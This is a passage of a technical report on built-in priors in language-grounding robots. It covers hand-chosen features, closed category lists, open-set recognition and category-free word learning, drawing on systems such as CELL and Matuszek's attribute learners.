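# Built-in priors and fixed categories in robots that learn language: how they limit behaviour and how they limit learning

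## What language grounding is and what designers build into it

Language grounding is the connection between a word or other symbol and what it stands for in perception or action. To follow the request "pick up the cup", a robot has to match "cup" to a pattern in its camera image and "pick up" to a series of motor commands for gripping the cup firmly and lifting it. In the survey *Robots That Use Language*, Tellex, Gopalan and colleagues (2020) add that the request leaves much unstated, such as that the robot should avoid spilling any water in the cup.

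Before the robot learns anything, designers decide what it measures, which things it can recognise, how its arm can move and what stands on the table in front of it. Each decision is a prior, which here means anything fixed before learning that favours some interpretations or behaviours over others. Statisticians use the word more narrowly, for the probabilities assigned before seeing data, but here it also covers a list of colours or a cleared table. Priors make the learning problem small enough for the robot to handle, but they also prevent it from learning some things. How much that limitation matters depends partly on what one thinks grounding requires, which researchers disagree about.

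### Harnad's question and Ziemke's stronger demand

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which examines the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. He asked how such symbols could mean something to the system itself, when all their meaning seems to come from the people who read them. He illustrated the problem with a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. A reader who knows no Chinese looks up one string of characters and finds only more strings. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually decipher them, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and their experience of the world. Someone who had to learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone could never start, and Harnad thought this case was closer to that of a purely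 symbolic mind.

His proposed solution starts with the senses. The system first forms copies of what objects project onto its sense organs, which it can compare to judge whether two things look alike. It then filters those copies, keeping only the features that reliably separate members of a category from everything a person might confuse with them. The name of the category attaches to the output of that filter. Once some names are connected to the world in this way, they can be combined to define others. If "horse" and "stripes" are connected, then "zebra" can mean "horse" and "stripes" together, and a person who has never seen a zebra could recognise one at first sight.

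Composition of this kind yields a large vocabulary with little effort, but only from what the base already contains. Harnad allowed that some of the base might be innate, but argued that people must learn most of it because evolution could hardly have anticipated every category they would need. Programmers can't anticipate every category either. He described scene-understanding programs that answer questions sensibly until they meet a case their programmers didn't foresee. For example, nothing in such a program may imply that a telephone stays in the room after the caller hangs up and leaves. Harnad compared adding symbolic rules for such cases to looking up more words in a dictionary, because the rules still define symbols only by other symbols.

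Tom Ziemke, another cognitive scientist, argued in the late 1990s that grounding requires more. *Not cheating on the Turing Test* (Alberts, 2020) quotes his requirement that an agent's behaviour, and the mechanisms underneath it, be "intrinsic and meaningful to itself" and independent of an outside designer or observer. A pocket calculator fails because its sums mean something only to the person using it. A program by Terry Regier that learned to label spatial relations such as "on" and "into" also fails. *Ziemke on "Rethinking Grounding"* (Shaw, 2000) gives Ziemke's two objections: the program had no use for its labels, and even if it had, its internal structure rested only on Regier's design ideas. Neural networks that learn more of the job for themselves only partly address the second objection, because somebody still chooses the number of units and layers. Ziemke's model of proper grounding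 was the bee, whose ultraviolet vision matches the ultraviolet patterns on flowers. A typical robot, by contrast, has ultrasonic and infrared sensors because its designer or buyer thought them useful.

Harnad (2000) rejected the view that every prior counts against a robot. In *Re: Ziemke on "Rethinking Grounding"*, a reply to Shaw, he argued that Ziemke had confused two kinds of dependence. An ungrounded symbol system depends on an outside reader for its meaning, while any artefact depends on a designer for its existence, and only dependence on a reader is a defect. "Performance has to be autonomous, but design certainly does not," he wrote, and he saw nothing wrong with imposing constraints on a system to get it to perform. But he required that the system eventually do everything people do with words and things, including learning and adapting, without anyone controlling it. He considered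 its grounding trivial until it came near that level.

Harnad's reply is more useful than Ziemke's demand for judging priors. Harnad's test counts a prior as a fault when it stops the system from learning something a person could learn, so it can at least separate a well-chosen list of categories from a badly chosen one. Ziemke's demand rules out both, as does the even stricter demand, made by some philosophers, that designers supply no meaning at all.

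Alberts reads Ziemke's demand as grounding in a strong sense and contrasts it with the weak sense most engineers work with, which means tying words to percepts well enough that a robot responds to a spoken command as the speaker wanted. Alberts doubts that anyone could meet the strong demand for human language without building something close to an artificial human, and is unsure what purpose that would serve. Even Harnad conceded in a footnote that grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem for models of the mind, and that it matters to AI in general only where it improves performance, which he thought most likely in robotics and machine vision. The rest of this report uses "grounding" in the weak sense.

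### A tabletop robot with 72 commands

Engineers often treat the meaning of a word as a classifier, a program that takes in data about something and outputs yes or no. Matuszek's 2018 overview, *Grounded Language Learning*, gives the example of a person who points out several objects to a robot and calls them lemons. The robot trains a classifier on those examples, and from then on "lemon" refers to whatever the classifier accepts.

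An imaginary robot shows how much a designer has to decide before this can work. It is an arm beside a table, with a camera overhead. Its designers gave it four colours (red, yellow, green, blue), three shapes (cube, ball, cylinder), three actions (put, push, drop) and two locations (the tray and the mat). Every full command names an action, a target and a location, as in "put the blue cube on the tray". Four colours and three shapes make 12 possible targets, so the robot has 3 × 12 × 2 = 72 full commands. The format comes from a robot that Hristov and colleagues built in 2017. As Alberts describes it, that robot reduced each instruction to an action, a target and a location, and took its actions, colours and shapes from lists fixed beforehand.

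Matuszek writes the step from sentence to object as a product of probabilities:

score = P(command | sentence) × P(description | image) × P(object | command, description)

A language model gives the probability that the sentence expresses a given formal command. A perceptual model gives the probability that a given description of the scene fits the camera image. The last term scores how well a candidate object, such as one cube on the table, fits both the command and the description. The robot chooses the combination of command, description and object with the highest product. The formal command consists of predicates, which are symbols that are true or false of things in the scene, such as blue(x) and cube(x). In the tabletop robot, the command can only be one of the 72, and the description can only use four colours and three shapes. Every other reading starts with probability zero, and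 no number of examples can raise it.

Now someone sets a teal mug on the table and says "wipe the teal mug". The designers' decisions limit the robot's response in four places.

Designers first choose the features, which are quantities computed from sensor data that the robot uses to tell things apart. Suppose this robot computes each object's average colour and the area and outline of its silhouette from above. These features can represent teal, whose colour values fall between those of green and blue, but they don't measure whether an object is hollow. If the mug's handle is hidden from the camera, the mug and a solid cylinder of the same width and colour produce the same values, and no later stage can tell them apart.

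The next obstacle is the closed set of categories into which the robot sorts what it senses. The robot must choose from this set, so it must classify the mug as a blue cylinder or a green one. Combining existing categories, as in Harnad's recipe for "zebra", does not help. If the robot gives each object exactly one colour, "blue and green" describes nothing on the table, and "cylinder with a handle" requires a word for handles. Hristov and colleagues recognised this weakness in their own system and, as Alberts reports, suggested that a future robot might ask its user to label a new hue such as teal.

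"Wipe" fails for a different reason. The robot's only actions are three programs for moving the arm, and none of them, alone or in sequence, presses a cloth against a surface and moves it back and forth. A user could teach the robot to recognise the sound of the word, or even to recognise wiping when a person does it, but the robot would still have no movement to link to the word.

The designers also fixed the surroundings. They cleared the table, chose a plain background and spaced the objects apart so that the robot could treat each patch of colour as one object. This assumption holds for the mug as long as it stands alone. If it stands in front of a green kettle, the two may merge into one patch, which the robot will then try to classify as a cube, ball or cylinder.

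A designer could repair most of this by hand, though some repairs take much more work than others. Teal needs only a new category for a feature the robot already has. The mug probably needs a new feature as well, and "wipe" needs a new movement, a cloth and some way of sensing pressure. Each addition also multiplies the number of possible commands. A fifth colour raises it from 72 to 90, "mug" as a fourth shape then raises it to 120, and a fourth action raises it to 160. The new commands include "drop the teal mug on the tray", which nobody wanted when they added teal and mugs. In autonomous learning, the robot would acquire new features, categories, skills or goals without a designer adding them, and perhaps nobody would have checked the resulting commands.

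### Alberts's argument and two kinds of limit

That worry about control is half of an argument Lize Alberts made in a philosophy thesis at Stellenbosch University, which reviewed robots and simulated agents built to learn language. Alberts found that each of the robots relied on strong prior constraints to function, including limits on the types of features it could recognise, a restricted environment (usually a tabletop), and knowledge or categories that people had written in beforehand. Ripley, a robot arm that Deb Roy and colleagues described in 2004, is a typical example. It could hand over "the red one on your left" and keep track of objects it was no longer looking at. But its designers had hand-coded most of the structure of its vocabulary, and it learned from examples only such things as which range of colours counts as red or which weights count as light.

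Alberts was not surprised by this. A child who hears a new word has a human body, human perceptual habits and a community of speakers to narrow down what the word might mean. These robots had none of that, and Alberts describes them as essentially complex classifiers and executors of commands, into which designers must build whatever knowledge the task assumes. Alberts concludes that many constraints are necessary to keep the robots' behaviour "within the desired boundaries".

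Alberts places bootstrapped learners at the opposite extreme. These systems start with little built-in knowledge and use what they have learned to learn more. The examples in the thesis are simulated agents, including one that learned to follow written instructions in virtual rooms by earning rewards for picking up the right object. Such agents needed thousands of attempts to learn simple words. Alberts thinks they are as unlike human learners as the hand-coded robots are, because people have similar bodies and a shared culture that spare them most wrong guesses. The designers also constrained these agents by making the simulated worlds very simple.

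The argument is that priors make learning feasible and keep behaviour within bounds. The first claim has good support. Tellex and colleagues place language-using robots along a spectrum and observe that a system with less specified in advance is more general but faces a harder learning problem. The second claim is harder to assess, because "within bounds" can refer to limits on what the robot can take a word or scene to mean or on what it can physically do. The tabletop robot has both, since its colours and shapes limit interpretation and its three arm programs limit action, and it is easy to attribute the effect of one limit to the other.

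Suppose a user says "push the red cube to the tray" while someone's hand is resting between the two. The robot interprets the command correctly and pushes the cube into the hand. Its closed list of shapes did not prevent this and arguably made it more likely, since the robot has no category for hands. Or suppose the user says "drop the blue cylinder on the mat", meaning a wooden block, and the robot picks the teal mug. The mug breaks, even though the designers approved every movement the robot made. Designers can sometimes loosen the limits on interpretation without loosening the limits on action. A robot with a cap on its force and a boundary around its workspace could learn the word "teal", or a thousand other words for things, with the cap and boundary still in place, though a larger vocabulary would still give it more ways to choose the wrong object.

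Tellex and colleagues make a more exact case for control. When designers define a robot's symbols by hand and express commands in a formal logic, existing algorithms can turn the formulas into behaviour with guarantees on performance and correctness. Methods that learn the symbols from data handle the varied speech of untrained users better but offer few such guarantees. The guarantees are a real advantage of hand-built priors, but they cover only the step from formula to movement. The robot must first decide that the formula is what the speaker meant and that the object in the camera image is a blue cylinder, and it can get either of these wrong.

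Alberts asserts the benefit for control but does not measure it. The thesis cites no experiment that loosened a robot's constraints and counted how often it then did something unwanted. The results it reports concern whether systems recognised the right object or carried out the right instruction. Most of the systems date from between 1995 and 2018, before vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. A VLA absorbs many of its priors from examples, including data from the web, so it fits neither of the extremes that Alberts compared.

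## Hand-chosen features: what the robot can tell apart

A robot's features take effect before its other priors, because the robot learns everything else from them. Two systems built fifteen years apart show how much the choice of features matters. One learned words from the outlines of toys and the other from colour and area, and each system's mistakes follow closely from what its designers chose to measure.

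### CELL: learning words from outlines

Two years before Ripley, *Learning words from sights and sounds* (Roy and Pentland, 2002) described CELL (Cross-channel Early Lexical Learning), a program that learned words from recordings of parents playing with their infants. Nobody transcribed the speech or labelled the images, so CELL had to work out where words begin and end in continuous speech, which objects are of the same kind, and which sounds go with each kind.

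The designers gave the robot a fixed way of measuring sound. They trained a neural network beforehand on transcribed American English to estimate, every hundredth of a second, the probability of each of 40 phonemes (speech sounds such as "b" or "sh"). It identified the phoneme correctly slightly under 60% of the time, which was good enough for comparing syllables. Any stretch of sound between two phoneme boundaries counted as a possible word if it contained a vowel.

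CELL's designers also gave it a fixed way of measuring shape, which Roy (2002) describes in detail in *Grounded Spoken Language Acquisition*. The program separates the object from a plain background and finds the outer edge of its silhouette. For every pair of points on that edge, it computes the distance between them, divided by the largest such distance, and the angle between the directions of the edge at the two points. It then builds a histogram of how often each combination of distance and angle occurs. The histogram stays the same if the object turns in the image or appears larger, and it leaves out everything inside the outline. To compare two histograms x and y, CELL adds up (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / (xᵢ + yᵢ) over all their bins. It stores 15 views of each object and uses the sum of the four best matches as the visual distance between two objects.

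CELL learns in two stages. It keeps the last five utterances in a short-term memory, each with the object in view at the time. When a new utterance arrives, a "recurrence filter" searches for stretches of sound that also occur in another utterance in that memory, alongside a similar shape. If a mother says "look at the ball" and then "do you want the ball?", the filter pairs the sound "ball" with the ball's outline and copies the pair into long-term memory. It also pairs "the" with the outline, so many of the stored pairs are wrong.

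To weed these out, CELL takes each stored pair in turn as a candidate word. It draws an acoustic radius around the candidate's sound and a visual radius around its shape. For every other stored pair, A is 1 if the sound falls within the acoustic radius and 0 if it doesn't, and V is 1 or 0 in the same way for the shape. CELL then computes the mutual information between A and V, which measures how much a match in sound reveals about a match in shape:

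I(A; V) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log [ pᵢⱼ / (aᵢ vⱼ) ]

The indices i and j each take the values 0 and 1. Of all the stored pairs, pᵢⱼ is the share for which A is i and V is j, aᵢ is the share for which A is i, and vⱼ is the share for which V is j. Suppose long-term memory holds 100 pairs, of which 10 sound like "dog" and 10 look like a dog. If 8 pairs do both, the mutual information is about 0.26 bits (with base-2 logarithms). If 10 pairs sound like "yeah" and only one of them looks like a dog, the number expected by chance, the mutual information is zero.

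CELL searches for the two radii that make this number as large as possible. The search sets how broad the word's meaning is, since a small visual radius leaves out most dogs and a large one takes in horses. If the maximum passes a fixed threshold, CELL makes the candidate a word entry and deletes the stored pairs that the entry covers. The designers fixed only the measurements from which CELL formed its categories, and wrote no list of words or shapes in advance.

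Roy and Pentland tested CELL with six caregivers, whose infants were 8 to 11 months old. They used 42 toys, six from each of seven classes: balls, dogs, shoes, keys, horses, cars and trucks. Each caregiver played with one toy at a time, was not asked to teach any words, and produced about 1,300 utterances. Only about one word in 13 referred directly to the toy. A camera on a robot arm photographed each toy 209 times, and CELL received 15 of these photographs with each utterance. Roy and Pentland then judged the 15 highest-scoring entries for each caregiver by hand. For comparison, they ran a version that ignored the images and kept the most frequently repeated stretches of speech, along with whatever toy was present.

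| Share of word entries that | CELL | Sound alone |
|---|---|---|
| start and end at word boundaries | 28% | 7% |
| contain a single English word, allowing small errors at the edges | 72% | 31% |
| also pair that word with a fitting object | 57% | 13% |

The gap in the last row is expected, as Roy points out, because the sound-only version never used the images to choose its entries. The other two rows are more interesting because they show that seeing the toys helped the program cut speech into words. The score for meaning ranged from 25% to 84% across caregivers, and entries further down the list were worse.

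The score for meaning was also generous. CELL paired "lace" with a shoe, and Roy and Pentland accepted this as correct because the word was clearly tied to a specific object. A lace lies mostly within the outline of the shoe, and the histogram describes the silhouette as a whole, so CELL had no separate measurement of the lace and could name only whole objects. Hearing "lace" does make it more likely that a shoe is in view, so the pairing was good by CELL's own standard, and more recordings of the same kind would have strengthened the mistake.

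The test used only outlines, which made colour words "unlearnable (ungroundable)", as Roy puts it. A robot version of CELL also had a colour histogram, and from 100 utterances about eight objects it learned that English speakers put the colour word before the shape word. Roy remarks that this robot, which could measure only colour and shape, might call an apple a "red ball" the first time it saw one.

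### Colour without shape

Hristov, Penkov and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice in *Grounding Symbols in Multi-Modal Instructions* (2017), the source of the imaginary tabletop robot's command format. Their system measured an object's red, green and blue values and its area in pixels. It learned three colour words (red, blue, yellow) and three words for construction pieces (cell, block, cube) from about 2,000 image patches, a quarter of them mislabelled. The labels came from a person who wore eye-tracking glasses and described a task while doing it.

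For each word, the system fitted a normal distribution to each of the four features and kept the features that varied little. Patches labelled "blue" had similar colour values but different areas, so the system defined "blue" by colour. Patches labelled "cube" came in several colours but had similar areas, so it defined "cube" by area. The system worked out for itself which features mattered for each word, but its only feature that could stand in for shape was area.

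The system recognised 93% of the colours and 56% of the shapes of new objects. It mistook a rubber duck for a cell and an arrow for a cube because each pair was about the same size. Most of the shape errors involved unfamiliar shapes. The system correctly named 23 of the 28 objects that belonged under one of the three shape words, but it gave a familiar name to 16 of the 20 objects with unfamiliar shapes. With unfamiliar colours, it made this mistake in only 1 of 14 cases.

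That difference matters if the robot is to ask its user for new words, as Hristov and colleagues suggested. With the colour features, the robot would ask at the right moment, but if it sees a duck as an ordinary cell, it has no reason to ask.

### Why more data does not help

The duck illustrates a general limit: a robot cannot learn different names for two objects if its features have the same values for both. The robot computes a list of feature values φ(x) for each object x, and its classifier applies some function g to that list to produce a name, g(φ(x)). If φ(a) = φ(b) for two objects a and b, then g(φ(a)) = g(φ(b)) for any g. Training can change g but not φ, which the designers fixed, so the limit holds for any learning method and any amount of data.

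Seen from above, a mug without a handle, 8 cm across, and a square block with 7.1 cm sides each cover about 50 square centimetres. If both are the same teal, a robot with the four features of Hristov and colleagues records the same numbers for both, say 30, 130 and 130 for colour and 5,000 pixels for area. If the robot is shown 1,000 such mugs and 1,000 such blocks, all correctly named, it receives the same four numbers 2,000 times, half the time with "mug" and half with "block". So whatever it learns to answer, it will be right half the time on average.

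Guessing at random does not help. If a share p of these objects are mugs and the robot answers "mug" with probability q, it is right with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is never more than the larger of p and 1 − p, so the robot can do no better than always giving the more common name.

Real measurements are noisy, so two objects rarely produce exactly the same values, but a robot can still confuse different kinds of object when their values overlap. Roy and Pentland found that two toy trucks could be further apart in CELL's measure of shape than a horse and a dog. A single cut-off on that distance, placed where the distributions for same-class and different-class pairs crossed, would have misjudged whether two toys belonged to the same class in 30.2% of comparisons. More photographs would have given a more precise estimate of the overlap but would not have removed it.

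CELL's histogram would easily distinguish the round mug from the square block. It would not distinguish the mug from a solid cylinder of the same size, because the two have the same silhouette from every direction, so 15,000 views would be no better than 15. To distinguish them, the robot needs to measure something the hollow affects, such as depth or perhaps weight.

The argument applies to prohibitions as well as names. If designers add the rule "never drop a mug" to a robot that measures only colour and area, the robot must either drop both the mug and the teal block or drop neither. Alberts's claim that priors keep behaviour within bounds therefore needs a qualification, because designers may be unable to state the bound they want when the robot measures too few features.

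### The case for few features

Roy and Pentland justify measuring so few features by pointing to Terry Regier's program for spatial words, which learned terms from several languages using a small set of geometric attributes. They argue that a general-purpose system with many more attributes would probably learn much more slowly and make more wrong generalisations at first. Each extra feature adds to what a new word might mean, a problem associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. CELL could not mistakenly learn that "ball" meant red or fuzzy, and about 1,300 utterances per caregiver were enough for it to learn something. *How children generalize novel nouns* similarly suggests that limiting the dimensions a new word might refer to may help children generalise it well.

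This argument is reasonable, but there is little evidence from CELL that a second feature would have hurt learning. In an earlier experiment, CELL learned shape and colour words at the same time, and Roy and Pentland report no significant interference between them.

Roy and Pentland also cite the shape bias in infants. Young children who have learned a name for one object tend to extend it to things of the same shape rather than the same colour, texture or size. Roy and Pentland say that this "somewhat" justifies giving CELL only shape. An experiment published the same year suggests that the justification is weaker than it looks. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) worked with 17-month-olds, who don't yet extend names systematically by shape. Once a week for seven weeks, eight of the children played with pairs of objects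 that had invented names such as "zup". The objects in each pair had the same shape and differed in everything else.

The experimenter then showed the children a new object, named it and asked them to fetch another object with that name. The trained children chose the object of the same shape in 70% of trials. Eight untrained children did so in 34%, about chance with three objects to choose from. Parents reported that over eight weeks the trained children also learned about 41 new object names in everyday life, compared with 14 for the untrained children. The groups were small, but a second experiment replicated the effect of training on how children extended new names to other objects.

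So children seem to acquire the bias by learning nouns, and *Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children's Exploration of Solid Objects* dates it to about two years of age. The infants in the CELL recordings were less than half that age. CELL therefore starts with a bias that infants probably get from learning words, the process it was meant to imitate.

For an engineer, the more important point is that the shape bias is only a preference. In the second experiment, Smith and colleagues taught some children names for things that shared a colour or a texture, and these children extended the names by colour or texture 67% of the time. A child with a shape bias can still learn "red", but CELL can't, because it is restricted to outlines. Alberts calls this restriction an extreme version of a pre-programmed bias. The jump in the trained children's vocabulary is a reason to have a robot try shape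 first, but not a reason to leave colour out.

### Features that networks learn

Designers now write few visual features by hand. Räsänen (2026), in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*, reviews the systems that now do CELL's task. One neural network turns a spoken description into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a photograph. Training adjusts both networks so that matching descriptions and photographs get similar lists and mismatched ones get different lists. These numbers are features, but nobody chooses what each one measures. The networks also do not use CELL's phoneme recogniser or its rules for dividing speech. Their early layers contain information about phonemes, the middle layers about syllables and the deeper layers about words.

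They need much more data, as Roy and Pentland's argument would predict. A 2016 model learned from 111,400 spoken descriptions, and a 2017 model used more than 300,000 photographs, though these showed everyday scenes rather than single toys against a plain background. Khorrami and Räsänen have since shown that a model can learn words from a simulated two to six months of experience in which objects are named only as often as infants hear them named. The model succeeded only after training on speech without images, and its visual network had already been trained separately.

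Some built-in help remains useful. Räsänen describes a speech model that, when trained on audiobooks, learned to tell apart the sounds of its training language better than those of a foreign one. It lost this advantage when trained on noisy recordings made in children's homes. Researchers recovered part of the advantage by giving the model ways to separate speech from other sounds and one speaker from another, and by artificially varying the recordings.

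Learned features can pick out things that nobody has named. Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, examined a network trained on video from an infant's viewpoint and transcripts of what the parents said. They found units that respond to particular visual concepts, including rugs, although the word "rug" never occurs in the transcripts. A robot with learned features might likewise already have one for lace when it first hears the word.

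Neural networks have biases too. A common test uses images in which shape and texture conflict, such as an aeroplane with the skin of an elephant. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) report that adults go by shape about 96% of the time, while neural networks typically do so only 20% to 40% of the time. They trained a standard network on images that were blurred, pale and low in contrast at first and became clearer during training, following the development of human sight from birth to age 25. With 1.5 million training images, the share of decisions by shape rose from 34% to 90%. A milder version reached 70% and was slightly better at ordinary recognition (65% against 63%). The bias towards shape still came from a human decision about which images to show and in what order, although nobody wrote a formula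 for shape.

The proof about identical values holds for these systems too, because φ can be a neural network or the camera itself. Räsänen reports that a model trained on photographs learned nouns but did poorly on verbs, probably because actions are hard to extract from still images. A photograph of a half-open door can look the same whether someone is opening it or closing it. Learned features can also merge things that the camera does distinguish. Training favours differences that help with the training task, so if no description depended on whether an object was hollow, the network might give the mug and the solid cylinder nearly the same numbers. A designer can predict on paper that a robot with four hand-chosen features will confuse a duck with a cell of the same size, but with learned features somebody has to think of the mug and the cylinder and test them.

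## Fixed lists of categories: what a word can mean

A robot may have no word for a difference it can measure. For example, the tabletop robot's features distinguish teal from blue, but it has only four colour names to choose from.

### Why a closed-set classifier always picks a name

A closed-set classifier assigns every input to one of the classes on its list. Many such classifiers compute a score for each class and then convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

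P(class j) = exp(vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(vₖ)

Here vⱼ is the score for class j, and the sum runs over all the classes on the list. Suppose a teal object scores 2.0 for blue, 1.6 for green and −1 each for red and yellow. The exponentials are about 7.39, 4.95, 0.37 and 0.37, which add up to 13.08. Blue therefore gets a probability of about 57%, green 38%, and red and yellow just under 3% each, so the robot treats the object as blue. The robot cannot answer "none of these", because the probabilities of the four colours have to add up to 100%.

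Softmax also discards evidence that nothing on the list fits. If all four scores were 10 lower, the object would presumably resemble none of the colours, but blue would still get 57% because every exponential would shrink by the same factor.

Classifiers that compare an object with the average member of each class can give a strange object a high probability for one class, so designers can't rely on low probabilities as a warning. Bendale and Boult (2014) explain why in *Towards Open World Recognition*. Suppose a robot places hues on a line, with typical blue at 0 and typical green at 1, and scores each colour by minus half the squared distance to it. An object halfway between them gets 50% for each. An object at −10, far from anything in the training data, scores −50 for blue and −60.5 for green, so softmax makes it more than 99.99% blue. The survey *Managing the unknown* (2023) attributes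 such errors to these classifiers dividing the entire feature space among the known classes, which leaves no region for anything else.

### A robot that adds words to its list

One way to loosen a closed list is to let the robot extend it. An early robot that followed route directions could learn new English words, but only as translations into a fixed control language. Nobody could teach it a task that the language had no symbols for, as Matuszek, Fox and colleagues explain in *Interactive Learning and its Role in Pervasive Robotics*. The same group's second system could create new symbols for colours and shapes, which removed part of this restriction (Matuszek, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2012, *A Joint Model of Language and Perception for Grounded Attribute Learning*).

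The designers still built a lot into this system. Its software found the tabletop in depth-camera readings and treated each connected clump of points above it as one object. It then computed one set of features from the colour image and another, for shape, from the depth readings. For six of the twelve attributes in the experiment, the designers supplied sentences, their logical meanings and the correct output of each classifier. The grammar allowed only attributes joined by "and", such as "orange and cube".

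The system had to learn the other six attributes from scenes in which a person pointed at some toys and someone described them, for example as "some red things". It received the sentence, the objects and the set the person had pointed to. The input did not specify that "red" was a colour, or even that "red" described the toys and "things" did not. The system created several new yes/no classifiers, each with a new symbol, and treated each unfamiliar word as a possible name for any new symbol or a possible synonym for an old one. It could also treat a word as having no visual meaning.

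To choose among these possibilities, the system used a version of the product of probabilities from the tabletop example. Instead of taking the single best interpretation, it added up all of them:

P(G | x, O) = Σ_z Σ_w P(z | x) P(w | O) P(G | z, w)

Here x is the sentence, O is the set of objects on the table, and G is the set of objects the speaker means. Each z is a possible logical meaning of the sentence, and each w is a possible set of yes/no answers from the classifiers. The last term is 1 if the meaning z picks out exactly the objects in G, and 0 otherwise. The link between "red" and a new symbol therefore grows stronger only if that symbol's classifier tends to accept the toys the person pointed at and reject the rest. Each scene adjusts the links and the classifiers together. At the end of one run, "red" had a weight of 3.27 for one of six new symbols and negative weights for the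 other five, while "thing" had a positive weight only for "no meaning".

Matuszek and colleagues collected 1,003 descriptions of 142 scenes and tested whether the system could select the right objects in new scenes. They measured precision (P, the share of selected objects that were correct), recall (R, the share of correct objects that were selected) and the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R). The system reached an F1 of 0.76. A version that looked words up in a hand-made thesaurus instead of parsing sentences reached 0.55, and a version that learned no new classifiers reached 0.14. In a sample run, the new colour classifiers were 97% accurate and the new shape classifiers 74%. The system learned new words poorly when it began with fewer than about 150 annotated sentences.

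The system could therefore add new colours to its list, but not new kinds of attribute. Matuszek acknowledged in 2018 that types such as "colour" were still predefined, with features designed for them beforehand. If a user had called a toy "ceramic", the system could only have treated the word as a colour, a shape, a synonym or a word without visual meaning.

The system had another advantage over softmax, because each attribute had its own yes/no classifier and all of them could return no. A teal object could be classified as neither blue nor green. But these classifiers used logistic regression, which draws a flat boundary through the feature space and accepts everything on one side of it, so an object very unlike the training examples could still be classified as blue with high confidence.

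### Refusing to answer

In open-set recognition, a classifier must also judge whether an input belongs to any of its classes. The simplest method is to set a probability threshold. If the robot names a colour only when its probability exceeds 60%, it does not name the teal object, which reached 57%, but it also does not name a badly lit blue cube that reaches 55%. With a threshold of 50%, it names both. A higher threshold makes the robot reject more unfamiliar objects, but also more familiar ones.

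Bendale and Boult call the danger of accepting too much "open space risk". For the class "blue", this is roughly the share of the region labelled blue that lies far from every blue training example. They prove that a suitable threshold can reduce this risk to zero if the scores fall steadily with distance from the examples. But they add that a classifier with such a threshold may barely generalise, since it may accept little except near-copies of its training examples.

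Designers could also train an extra class called "other", but they can't collect examples of everything a robot might meet. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) proposed OpenMax, which needs no such class in training. For each known class, OpenMax stores the average pattern of scores across all the known classes. A photograph of a hammerhead shark, for example, usually also raises the scores for other sharks and for whales. If a new image scores highest for "hammerhead" but its pattern is unusually far from the hammerhead average, OpenMax lowers that score and moves the difference to "unknown".

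The test used 80,000 images, including 15,000 from unknown classes and 15,000 artificial patterns built to fool the network. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold. It did less well with unknown things that closely resembled a known class, such as another species of shark. Teal is this kind of unknown because it is close to two colours on the robot's list.

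Classifiers that recognise their known classes more accurately also tend to be better at refusing unknown ones, so work on ordinary recognition helps with refusal too. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on some classes from standard image collections and held others back. They found a correlation of 0.95 between a classifier's accuracy on the known classes and how reliably it gave known images higher scores than unknown ones. In a larger test with 1,000 known classes, the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they didn't.

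Open-vocabulary models, which learn from captioned web images and can match a picture against any list of names, still face a trade-off between recognising what is on the list and refusing what isn't. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that the list a user supplies is still finite, so these models are closed-set in use. They showed six of the models 50,000 photographs twice, once with the right name on the list and once without it. They then pooled the correct answers from the first round with all the answers from the second, which were necessarily wrong. When they set the threshold for accepting an answer so that it kept 95% of the correct ones, roughly half of the accepted answers came from the second round. When they set it so that 95% of accepted answers were correct, the models kept fewer than 12% of their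 correct answers. Adding more and more names to the list made both recognition and refusal worse.

Newer models recognise more, but far from everything. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 such models, released between 2021 and 2025, on images of 560 mostly unusual concepts. No model recognised the concept in as many as 80% of the images, or in as many as 60% of a harder subset. The average on the harder subset rose from 23% for the 2021 models to 52% for the 2025 ones, though part of that rise may be because the researchers chose images that a 2021 model matched poorly.

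A robot learns nothing from a refusal, even a correct one. If it refuses a teal mug, a green kettle and a hand, it gives all three the same label, "unknown", and it will refuse the next teal mug as well. Bendale and Boult explain that, to learn from these objects, a system must also collect the unknown examples, get names for them (from a person, in their version) and add the new classes to the classifier. The last step is quick in their system because it only averages the features of the newly named examples. But it does not change the features themselves, so it would not help with the rubber duck in Hristov's experiment, which never looked unknown.

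### Learning words without preset categories

A more radical approach drops the list of categories altogether. Richards, Darvish and Matuszek (2020), in *Learning Object Attributes with Category-Free Grounded Language from Deep Featurization*, trained one yes/no classifier for each word people used, without deciding in advance whether the word named a colour, a shape or a type of object. They took five images of each of 300 household objects and collected 7,455 descriptions from crowd workers. An image counted as a positive example of a word if the word appeared more than once in its descriptions. Since people rarely mention what an object is not, they used images with very different descriptions as negative examples.

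Although half of the classifiers had two positive examples or fewer, the system learned to apply words such as "electric", which no designer had planned for. Its average F1 was 0.680. An earlier method, which used hand-designed features and trained several classifiers per word, reached 0.668 with colour and shape features combined, 0.663 with shape alone and 0.435 with colour alone. The lead over the combined features is 0.012, but scores varied by about 0.06 between runs, so it is unclear whether dropping the categories helped or hurt.

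Pillai, Matuszek and Ferraro (2021), in *Neural Variational Learning for Grounded Language Acquisition*, tried something similar with 72 toys and food items and 22 words. Each image gave 703 features, 3 for colour and 700 for shape, according to an earlier account of the method, *Deep Learning for Category-Free Grounded Language Acquisition* (Pillai, Ferraro and Matuszek). A neural network learned to compress these features into a short list of numbers from which it could approximately reconstruct the originals. The researchers then trained one classifier per word on these short lists. They compared this system with one that had preset categories and another that had neither categories nor compression.

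| Average F1 for | Preset categories | No categories, raw features | No categories, compressed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour words | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| shape words | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
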